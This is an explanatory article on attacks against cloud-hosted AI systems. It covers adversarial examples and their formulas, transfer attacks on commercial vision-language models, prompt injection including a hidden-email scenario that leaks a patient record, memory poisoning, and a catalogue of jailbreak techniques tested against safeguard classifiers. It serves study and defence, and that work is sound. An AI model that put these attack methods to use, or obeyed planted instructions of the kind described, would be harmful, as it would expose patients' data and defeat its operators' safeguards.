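# Attacks on AI systems and the control of cloud-hosted models and data

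## What an AI system in the cloud consists of, and who can attack it

An AI system consists of a trained model and the data, software and computers that make it usable, any of which can be attacked. Attackers can feed the model inputs that cause errors, tamper with the data it learns from, extract secrets from its answers, or break into the machine it runs on. The organisation that uses the model often rents that machine from a cloud operator, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs data centres and sells the use of them over the network. In *Cloudbusting*, a policy brief for the Atlantic Council, Brackett (2025) finds that cloud services are used at every stage of AI work, from storing data to connecting the finished model with its users. Renting brings in people whom a purely technical account of attacks would leave out, including the operator's own staff, other customers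 whose software runs on the same hardware, and governments that can give the operator orders.

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant for its correspondence. It downloads an open-weight language model, meaning that the developer has published the model's learned numbers for anyone to copy. The model has 70 billion of these numbers at two bytes each, so the file is 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The hospital trains the model further on its own patient letters so that the drafts match its vocabulary and house style. The assistant reads incoming email, looks up the patient and drafts a reply for a member of staff. All of this runs on a US company's machines in Frankfurt.

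### Training, weights and inference

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. Training sets them. For a language model, the training program takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that really came next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The program then shifts each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

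w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Developers therefore scrape text from a wide range of websites, far more than anyone could read.

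Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, along with training on human judgements of the model's answers, to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The hospital fine-tunes the model on patient letters. In both cases, training changes the model's weights, and no programmer has written down the resulting behaviour anywhere.

Running the trained model is called inference. The computer calculates probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The weights don't change during this process. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model without asking the developer, so commercial developers that sell answers over the internet usually keep their weights private.

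### The layers of a hosted system

The bottom layer consists of a building with power, cooling and network lines, and racks of servers whose chips do the arithmetic. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists resource pooling as one of five essential characteristics of a cloud, meaning that the operator serves many customers, or tenants, from the same hardware and reassigns it as demand shifts. A tenant such as the hospital may be able to specify a country or a data centre, but it generally neither knows nor controls the exact location of the hardware it uses.

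Software then divides up the hardware. A program called a hypervisor splits one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Containers are a finer division. Each container packages one program with the libraries it needs, and several containers share a single operating system. Much of the separation between tenants therefore depends on software, which can have flaws.

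Storage holds the weights, the patient letters, the logs and the backups. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, recommends encrypting weights on disk and in transit, restricting access by role, and keeping the file on secure servers rather than local devices. Control of the encryption keys then matters as much as control of the disk. Disk encryption also stops protecting the weights once the assistant is running, because an ordinary server has to decrypt them to calculate with them.

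The model server is the program that loads the weights, takes requests and returns output. Other software reaches it through an interface (an API), which can check who is calling, limit the number of calls and log them. The application on top of the server, in this case the correspondence assistant, assembles the model's input from the hospital's standing instructions (the system prompt), the new email and any records it has fetched. It then shows the output on a screen as a draft or, in more ambitious designs, sends it to another program as a command.

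### Who can touch what

The developer of the open-weight model chose the training data and ran the training, and any defect from that stage is also in the hospital's downloaded copy. After publication, the developer can neither inspect nor recall that copy. The hospital is the tenant and, within the terms of the developer's licence, also the model owner of the fine-tuned version. It controls everything from the operating system upwards. Its users, the clerks and doctors, can type requests and read answers. In a commercial model service, by contrast, the model owner keeps the weights and can replace the model at any time.

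The cloud operator owns the servers and runs the hypervisor underneath the hospital's virtual machine. This ordinarily gives it technical access to the machine's memory, which confidential computing, a family of hardware protections, aims to prevent. Other tenants can reach the hospital's systems or data only if the isolation between tenants fails. People who email the hospital have no account, but every message they send becomes part of the model's input. Governments usually act by giving binding orders to the companies that have access to the machines, rather than by accessing the machines themselves. A US statute, the CLOUD Act, extends such orders to data that US companies hold abroad.

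### Who answers for which layer

Mell and Grance sort cloud services by how much the customer controls. A customer that rents infrastructure gets bare machines, mostly virtual, and controls the operating system, storage and applications. On a managed platform, it controls its applications and perhaps a few settings. With a finished service, used through a browser or a program interface, it controls little beyond its own user settings. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), applies this scheme to AI. It classifies open models that a customer deploys itself as rented infrastructure, model catalogues such as Amazon's Bedrock as platforms, and products such as ChatGPT as finished software. Together, the two documents divide the work roughly as follows.

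| Layer | Rented machines | Managed platform | Finished service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, chips, network | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Operating system, model server | Tenant | Operator | Operator |
| Model | Tenant obtains, checks and deploys it | Operator offers a selection; tenant evaluates and chooses | Operator |
| Application and its filters | Tenant | Tenant, with the operator's tools | Operator; tenant configures |
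| Data and rules of use | Tenant | Tenant, with the operator's encryption and identity tools | Tenant, with the operator's encryption and identity tools |

Because the hospital rents machines, it has to do nearly all the work itself. Microsoft advises customers to start instead with a finished product, which demands the least responsibility and expertise, and to build custom models only if they have deep knowledge of data science and security. Microsoft sells such products, but the advice is reasonable for a hospital without a security team. With a finished assistant, the hospital would have no model server to patch, but it would have less control, because its letters would pass through software that the operator writes, runs and can alter.

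CoSAI's guiding principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, so that firms cannot blame each other after an incident. Its worked example is a customer chatbot that discloses personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection, an instruction planted in the text that the model reads. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the cloud operator for the isolation that limits the damage. The application developer is accountable for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and preparing for incidents. The hospital is both the application developer and the deploying organisation. It also downloaded its model without a supply contract that would let it demand a remedy.

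The principle is less clear in practice. CoSAI's matrix lists the customer's part on a managed platform as "shared" for the data, the application and the platform, which makes it easy for each party to blame the other. The framework also leaves the consequences of a failure to law and contract, under which the organisation that faces the public may well be the one that pays. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that cost an airline 812.02 dollars because its chatbot had contradicted the company's bereavement policy.

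### What an attack can violate, and with what access

Security engineers classify attacks by the property that the attacker violates. Integrity means that the system works as intended and that nobody has tampered with its data. An attacker violates it by sending an email that causes the assistant to put a wrong dose into a draft. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, such as a patient letter or the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for both, as is usual in research on machine-learning attacks. Availability means that users get their answers in time. An attacker can violate it by flooding the server with requests or by sending inputs that force the model into unusually long computation.

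For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse. This means getting round the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its output. Nothing needs to leak or break, because the model could already produce the output that the user was not supposed to have.

Besides the attacker's goal, the NIST taxonomy considers the type of system and the stage of the attack. A predictive model that sorts X-rays into two classes is vulnerable to different attacks than a generative model. During training, an attacker can corrupt the data, code or weights, and the damage shows up later. During deployment, the attacker targets the finished model through its inputs and outputs.

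The taxonomy's access dimension helps identify who could carry out an attack. Vassilev and colleagues list four kinds of access for generative systems. Control of training data belongs to anyone who can add documents to the web pages that the developer scraped or to the hospital's collection of letters. Query access, the ability to send requests and see answers, belongs to the staff and to anyone with a stolen login. Resource control is control over material that the system takes in while it runs, and everyone who sends email has some. Model control, the ability to change weights, belongs to the hospital and to any intruder who can write to its storage. With an open-weight model, everyone has model control in a sense, because they can download the original, alter it and offer the altered version to others.

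The remaining dimension is the attacker's knowledge. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, and one with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define "white-box" more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data and training settings, and call the many intermediate cases grey-box. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the strongest possible attacker. The hospital's assistant doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its fine-tuned weights are private but the model they derive from is public. An attacker can therefore practise on the public model. Some of the resulting inputs may also work on the assistant, since researchers have found attacks that transfer from open models even to closed commercial ones.

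### Weaknesses without a faulty line

Suppose someone discovers a bug in the hospital's model server. The maintainers find and correct the faulty lines of code, then publish a new version. The hospital can tell from its server's version number whether it is at risk, and an administrator installs the update that evening.

A weakness in the model itself rarely follows that pattern. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm summarising a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces such weaknesses to the interaction between training data and training algorithm. A flaw may not show until the system is deployed, or may appear in one setting and not another. Fixing it may mean retraining the model, with the system out of service in the meantime. Flaws are also harder to detect. CSET notes that defenders of ordinary software can check for a vulnerability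 without exploiting it, but that this seems less true of machine learning, where systems are more likely to be tailored to their users. The hospital may therefore have to attack its own assistant to learn whether an attack works.

Prompt injection shows why some of these weaknesses have no patch in sight. The model receives the system prompt, the email and the patient record as one run of text. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the usual defences as attempts to impose a division between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The Record, a security news site, quotes the agency as calling the attack a "residual risk" that organisations have to manage through careful design and operation because no product removes it. That can mean limiting what the assistant may do, which makes it somewhat less useful.

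Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms also lack formal proofs of security, and that most defences are used because they appear to work, so a newly discovered attack may defeat them. One exception is differential privacy, a way of training with added noise, which gives a mathematical bound on what an attacker can learn about any single record. Flaws in a model can also sometimes be located, and Vassilev and colleagues report attempts to find hidden triggers by examining a network's internal workings. But nobody can yet read through the hospital's model, with its 70 billion weights, the way a programmer reads code.

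### Fooling the model, entering the computer, commanding the operator

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computing platform to ordinary cybersecurity. This division is useful because the two kinds of attack need largely different defenses. A stranger can fool the hospital's model into writing a wrong draft just by sending an email through the normal route, while every program runs as designed. An intruder who knows nothing about machine learning can use a stolen password for the storage account to take both the weights and the letters, however well the model resists deceptive inputs.

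A party with authority over the system can also control it without attacking it. The operator can close an account under the terms of its contract, and a court can order the operator to hand over what it holds. Brackett's definition of trust in the cloud covers protection both from outside threats and from excessive interference or access by the operator. She complains that policy debates often concentrate on the operator's access and neglect the outside attacker. Research on machine-learning attacks tends to do the reverse. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 papers in that field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, and their own taxonomy has no category for a party entitled to give orders.

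If the hospital moved the assistant to a server in its own building, the cloud operator would no longer control the system, but the deceptive email would work just as well.

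## Small input changes that cause wrong outputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. Suppose the hospital adds a second model, an image classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "refer to a doctor". An attacker changes the brightness of the pixels in one X-ray too slightly for a radiologist to notice, and the classifier's answer changes from "refer to a doctor" to "normal".

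The classifier will also misread some X-rays that nobody has altered. The hospital can estimate how often this happens by testing the classifier on labelled images, but that error rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker, who searches for changes that make the model misread an image it would otherwise get right. An X-ray from a new type of scanner may also cause an error, because it looks unlike anything in the training data. An adversarial example can instead be almost identical to an image that the model classifies correctly, so a filter for unusual images may miss it.

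Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of using small input changes to cause wrong outputs to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups, one led by Szegedy and the other by Biggio, independently showed how to find such inputs for neural networks with the same calculus used to train them.

### Finding the change

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it. For an image x with correct label y and a model f, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

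maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every input value i

The budget ε limits how much an attacker can change any single input value. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 1/255 allows a change of one level. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead of maximising the loss for the correct one.

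With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Every value moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The iterated form takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

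x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α · sign(∂L/∂x_t))

If a value differs from the original by more than ε, "clip" moves it back to that limit. It also keeps brightness between 0 and 1. The iterated attack is slower but usually stronger, because the gradient at the starting point only approximates how the loss changes farther away.

A linear model shows why such small steps can do so much damage. Let its score be the sum of each input value times its weight, with a positive score meaning "normal". The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the small effects then push in the same direction, and the score rises by

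ε · Σ|w_i|

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the shift is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a standard logistic classifier, that is enough to move the probability of "normal" from 5% to 95%. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift from noise is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller.

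One explanation is that deep networks, though not linear, often behave roughly linearly close to a given input. Vassilev and colleagues also report another explanation, that models rely on features that predict the label well but don't match what people see. Either would help explain another finding they describe, that a single fixed pattern can cause errors when added to most images and can work across differently built networks.

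The method also works on audio. Carlini and Wagner altered a recording so that it sounded nearly the same but a speech recogniser transcribed it as a sentence they had chosen. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel value can, and text attacks mostly work by other means.

### Attacks through a cloud interface

A company that sells a model's answers over the internet doesn't normally give users the model's gradients, but an attacker can estimate them. If the interface returns confidence scores, the attacker changes the input slightly, sends it again and checks whether the score for the correct answer falls. Raising and lowering each of the 150,528 values separately would take 301,056 queries for a single step. Better search methods need far fewer, and Vassilev and colleagues say that recent attacks on classifiers typically need under 1,000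 queries.

Hiding the scores doesn't stop this, because one type of attack needs only the final label. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image, discarding any step that makes the answer correct again. But the model owner can log these queries, detect long runs of near-identical images and limit how many each account may send.

Transfer attacks avoid most of that scrutiny. The attacker runs the gradient attack on a substitute model whose weights are available and sends only the finished image to the target. This often works because different models trained for similar tasks learn similar boundaries between classes. Attackers commonly use several substitutes at once, since a change that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have evaded the commercial email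 filter Proofpoint using a substitute they had trained.

Recent work has focused on vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in text. These models typically have an encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers for the language model to use. An attacker can use public encoders as substitutes for a commercial model's encoder. The attacker alters a picture of a bird, for example, until the public encoders give it nearly the same numbers as a picture of a boat, and hopes that the commercial model will describe a boat.

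Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested how much querying the target model first improves an attack. Their method covers parts of the image, has a model describe what remains, and identifies the parts that change the description most when covered. It then concentrates the alterations there, using gradients from eight public encoders. In one version, an open model wrote the descriptions and the attackers never queried the target while building the image. In the other, they sent the target 121 queries per image. With ε = 16/255 and 100 image pairs, the version without queries succeeded on 93% of attempts against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the target raised those rates by only four to six percentage points.

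Newer models remain vulnerable, although some are harder to attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used four public encoders as substitutes and the same ε. They report success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two more substitutes raised the rates on the two GPT models to 73% and 75%. On a larger set of 1,000 image pairs, the four-encoder attack succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-6 Astra.

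Both teams count an attack as a success if a language model rates the resulting description at 0.3 or more for similarity to the target picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a lenient test, since the description of the altered image contained all the keywords that human annotators had chosen for the target picture in only 20% of cases on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded in 76% of cases on GPT-6 Luna in their main comparison but 58% in another test with the same ε, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

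The size of the change matters much more. Raising ε from 4/255 to 8/255 increased the attack's success rate from 13% to 44% of images for GPT-6 Astra and from 57% to 98% for Grok 4.7. People can sometimes see the larger changes. When Zhao and colleagues told volunteers to look for altered images, the volunteers spotted 27% of them at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Busy people who aren't looking for altered images would presumably spot fewer.

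The same team's attacks on chest X-rays succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4o and 83% of the time against Claude 3.7. The attacks made the models describe an X-ray as an unrelated everyday picture, an error a doctor would notice at once. The experiment didn't test whether an attack could change a model's answer from "tumour" to "no tumour", which would be more dangerous.

### Altered signs, faces and web pages

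An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign has to allow for distance, angle, light and the camera, whereas one who sends a file controls every pixel. Attackers usually simulate many such conditions and maximise the average loss over them, so that the pattern works in most views. Researchers have printed patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition, and have put black and white stickers on road signs that a classifier then misread. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs, made without access to the model, that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving.

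A broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), gave a much less alarming result. It tried published attacks against four car models from leading US brands, aiming to stop the cars from recognising stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the difference, because the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the academic models. But where an attack did work, it could work every time, as it did in 100% of trials against one function of one commercial system.

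Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory explains part of the gap. Once the system has detected a sign, it keeps it in memory until the car has passed, so an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments, independent of each other, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign in only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of approaches. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected at each moment is detected on 88% of approaches. Success rates for a single image can therefore greatly overstate how often hiding attacks work on the road and understate how often fake signs do.

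Criminals often don't use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector, which found that 100 of 4,600 web pages the detector had marked as uncertain were adversarial. The people who made them had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

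### Whether secret weights prevent these attacks

Keeping a model's weights private gives some protection, because attackers need the weights to compute the gradient. *ADVEDM* (2025), which attacks vision-language models that control robots, reports that its two methods lost about 20% and 30% of their success when the attackers knew nothing about the target. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that attacks developed on substitute models transfer less well to closed commercial models, because those differ more from the substitutes, though combining several substitutes strengthened the attack. Most of the road sign attacks failed on cars whose software the attackers couldn't inspect.

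Keeping a model's weights secret can protect it less as attacks improve, even if the weights never leak. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier transfer attack had a 20% success rate, and their own method reached 64% without querying the model. Published failures of attacks are also weak evidence that a model is safe. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) claims 26% targeted success on Claude 3.5, but when Zhao and colleagues ran its code on six newer commercial models, it never exceeded 4%. They lacked some images that the original attack used, so the gap may come from the set-up as much as from the models.

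GPT-6 Astra's relatively low attack success rates may be partly due to the secrecy of its weights, or its vision system may be harder to fool. Nobody outside OpenAI can determine how much secrecy contributes, because that would require attacking the model both with and without its weights. Either way, about half of the attempts at 16/255 still succeed.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

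Researchers have proposed many defences, but often tested them only against existing attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and designs an attack specifically for it. Some defences, for example, made the gradient useless without making the model more robust. Attackers got round several of these by replacing the part of the calculation that hid the gradient with a smooth approximation.

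Vassilev and colleagues report two large reviews of this kind. Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017, and Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 further defences in 2020. Neither team drew a random sample, so the results don't give a failure rate for all published defences. But 23 failures are a good reason to distrust any defence that has faced only standard attacks.

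In the most encouraging recent result, Zhao and colleagues passed their altered images through a purifier, a generative model that adds noise to a picture and then reconstructs it. At the stronger of two settings, the attack's success rate fell to between 6% and 8% on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. JPEG compression left it at 97% on GPT-4o. The purifier result calls for caution because they report no attack adapted to the purifier. They also note that the stronger setting comes close to generating a new image, which is a serious drawback for X-rays when the diagnosis depends on fine detail.

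Combining defences isn't a safe solution either. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 defences against various machine-learning risks but could include only 11 in a common test, where some weakened each other.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better. For each batch of training images, the developer first runs an attack to find damaging changes, then updates the weights so that the model gives the correct answer on the altered images:

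minimise over w the average of [ max L(f_w(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs about eleven gradient calculations per update instead of one. It also tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary images, and papers often leave out the comparison that would show by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this loss of accuracy for all 186 models in RobustBench, a public ranking of models tested with a standard set of four attacks. The models date from 2018 to 2024 and were tested on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, or on ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

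| Test and ε | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss against ordinary training, same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the table's first group classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3% under attack. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. After more than a decade of research, the leading defence still fails under attack on about a quarter of these tiny images, and a stronger attack could only lower its score. For the hospital, losing several percentage points of accuracy on ordinary X-rays could easily harm more patients than an attacker would.

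### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the classifier's most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B that of the runner-up.

Now let an attacker move the input by a distance r, measured as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The noisy copies before and after the move overlap, which limits how much the probabilities can change. In the worst case p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and p_B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The leading answer stays ahead as long as r is smaller than the certified radius:

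R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. No attack within that distance can change the answer, even if the attacker has the model's weights. In practice the system estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

But 0.64 is a short distance. A change of that length, spread evenly over 150,528 input values, alters each by less than half a brightness level. The one-level change in the linear example has a length of 1.52, and changing every value by 16 levels gives a length of about 24, so both fall outside the certificate. Stickers and rotations usually do too, because they alter many pixels greatly. More noise can extend the radius, but σ = 0.5 is already half the full brightness range, and a classifier that has to work on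 such grainy images loses accuracy.

The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. If the smoothed classifier wrongly labels an X-ray as normal, it is guaranteed to give the same wrong label to every altered version of the image within the radius.

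## Text that overrides a model's instructions

Language models follow written instructions, so an attacker can manipulate one by writing text, whereas fooling an image classifier requires calculating a change to the pixels. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its safeguards should refuse, such as directions for making a nerve agent. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, and the model follows them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and that of the user, who is the victim, in a prompt injection.

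A model can refuse a jailbreak, but refusing works badly against an injection because the email or web page that carries the hostile text may also contain what the user needs. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for agents, models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. An agent that halts at anything suspicious prevents the harmful action but leaves the user's task unfinished.

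### A pasted letter and a false memory

Suppose a doctor pastes a referral letter into the hospital's assistant and asks for a summary, and the letter's author has hidden an instruction in it. The instruction is part of the user's message, so software that trusts everything in that message will trust the instruction too. But the doctor didn't write it and gets a false summary because of it, so this is a prompt injection. If the doctor knew about the instruction and pasted the letter to bypass the assistant's restrictions, the same text would be a jailbreak. The distinction depends on what people know and intend, which a filter can't determine from the text.

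Long-term memory can make an attack hard to classify. Some assistants save notes from one session and add them to the model's input in later ones. Suppose an email falsely says that the blood clinic has a new telephone number, and the assistant saves it. Weeks later the assistant puts the number in letters to patients, who call it and give their details to a stranger. This isn't prompt injection under the strict definition, because the email contained no instruction. If the email had told the assistant to save the number, the saving would be an injection and the wrong letters its consequence.

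Researchers call both versions memory poisoning. A filter that looks for commands will miss a false statement, and by the time anyone notices the harm, the email may be gone. Recording where each memory came from and having staff confirm the important ones are more useful precautions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four ways research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026.

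### Why the model can't separate orders from data

Databases had a similar problem, and programmers solved it. Suppose a website builds a database command by joining a fixed piece of text to whatever a visitor types into the surname field. A visitor who types a fragment of command language instead of a surname can make the database execute it. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The website sends the command with a gap where the surname belongs, and the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value to search for, so it can't become part of the command.

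A language model does not separate instructions from data, because all of its input reaches it as one sequence of tokens. In the 2025 NCSC article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns that the similar names mislead security staff into expecting a cure for prompt injection as complete as the one for SQL injection.

Developers put markers between the parts of the input and train the model to give the system prompt more weight than an email. But the markers are also tokens, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency, so attackers can imitate the parts that get more weight. One attack in He and colleagues' tests forges the markers of the chat format. Several of Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks imitated instructions from the system's developer.

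### What a hostile email does

Suppose a stranger emails the hospital an ordinary question about an appointment. Below the question, in white text on a white background, is a passage addressed to any AI system that processes the message. The clerk sees only the question, but the assistant receives the email as plain text, where the hidden passage is as readable as the rest.

The passage presents looking up another patient's record as a routine step that the hospital requires before anyone can answer. Nasr and colleagues found this kind of framing effective even against a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, because the attack doesn't contradict the request. The passage makes the model more likely to write a call to the records program, and the model does so. The application confirms that the assistant may read records and runs the call. The record enters the model's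 input, and the model copies details from it into the reply.

The outcome depends on the assistant's design. If the assistant only writes drafts, the clerk may notice a stranger's diagnosis in the text, though a hurried clerk may miss it. If the assistant sends its own replies, the record leaves the hospital before anyone checks. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the assistant's tools allow. He also recommends logging the assistant's tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal them.

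### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets answers to one or a few forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions in a field. A universal jailbreak is much more useful to someone trying to build a weapon, who has many questions and would otherwise need a new trick for each.

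Fictional framing disguises a harmful request, for example as research for a thriller. Impersonation imitates the developer's own instructions. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long input with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Reconstruction attacks scatter the pieces of a question through harmless material, such as program code, and have the model assemble them. Obfuscation makes the model answer in riddles, codes or harmless substitute names. Automated attacks search for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply. GCG, a well-known method, sends 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens.

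Getting past a model's safeguards can make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they used two jailbreaks that scatter the request and disguise the answer, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

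### Classifiers that check requests and answers

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that looks for forbidden content. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trained such a pair on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The pair increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

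Each classifier checks only half of the exchange. A question scattered through program code can pass the input classifier, and an answer that calls chemicals "food flavorings" can pass the output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. To reduce the computation this required, they had a small model screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger model. In the final version, the first screen is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

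In tests of each system, outsiders could earn rewards for finding a single strategy that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
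|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small model, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then larger model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. Its refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic, during which it flagged one query in 2,000 but blocked none. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%.

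The low refusal rate and cost are impressive, but the evidence of greater robustness is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average. If flaws turn up independently, attempts at that rate would reveal one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The tests also used different protected models, and the rewards and questions changed during testing.

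The bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the system in the table's third row, but experts working outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A failed search therefore doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists. The classifiers seem to make such attacks slow and difficult, which gives some protection against people with little time or skill. But they protect only models that run behind them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier.

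### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which used fixed collections of attack texts or generic automated attacks. The team designed its attacks for each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their methods included gradient calculations, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the success of its earlier attempts) and a search that repeatedly rewrites the most promising texts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

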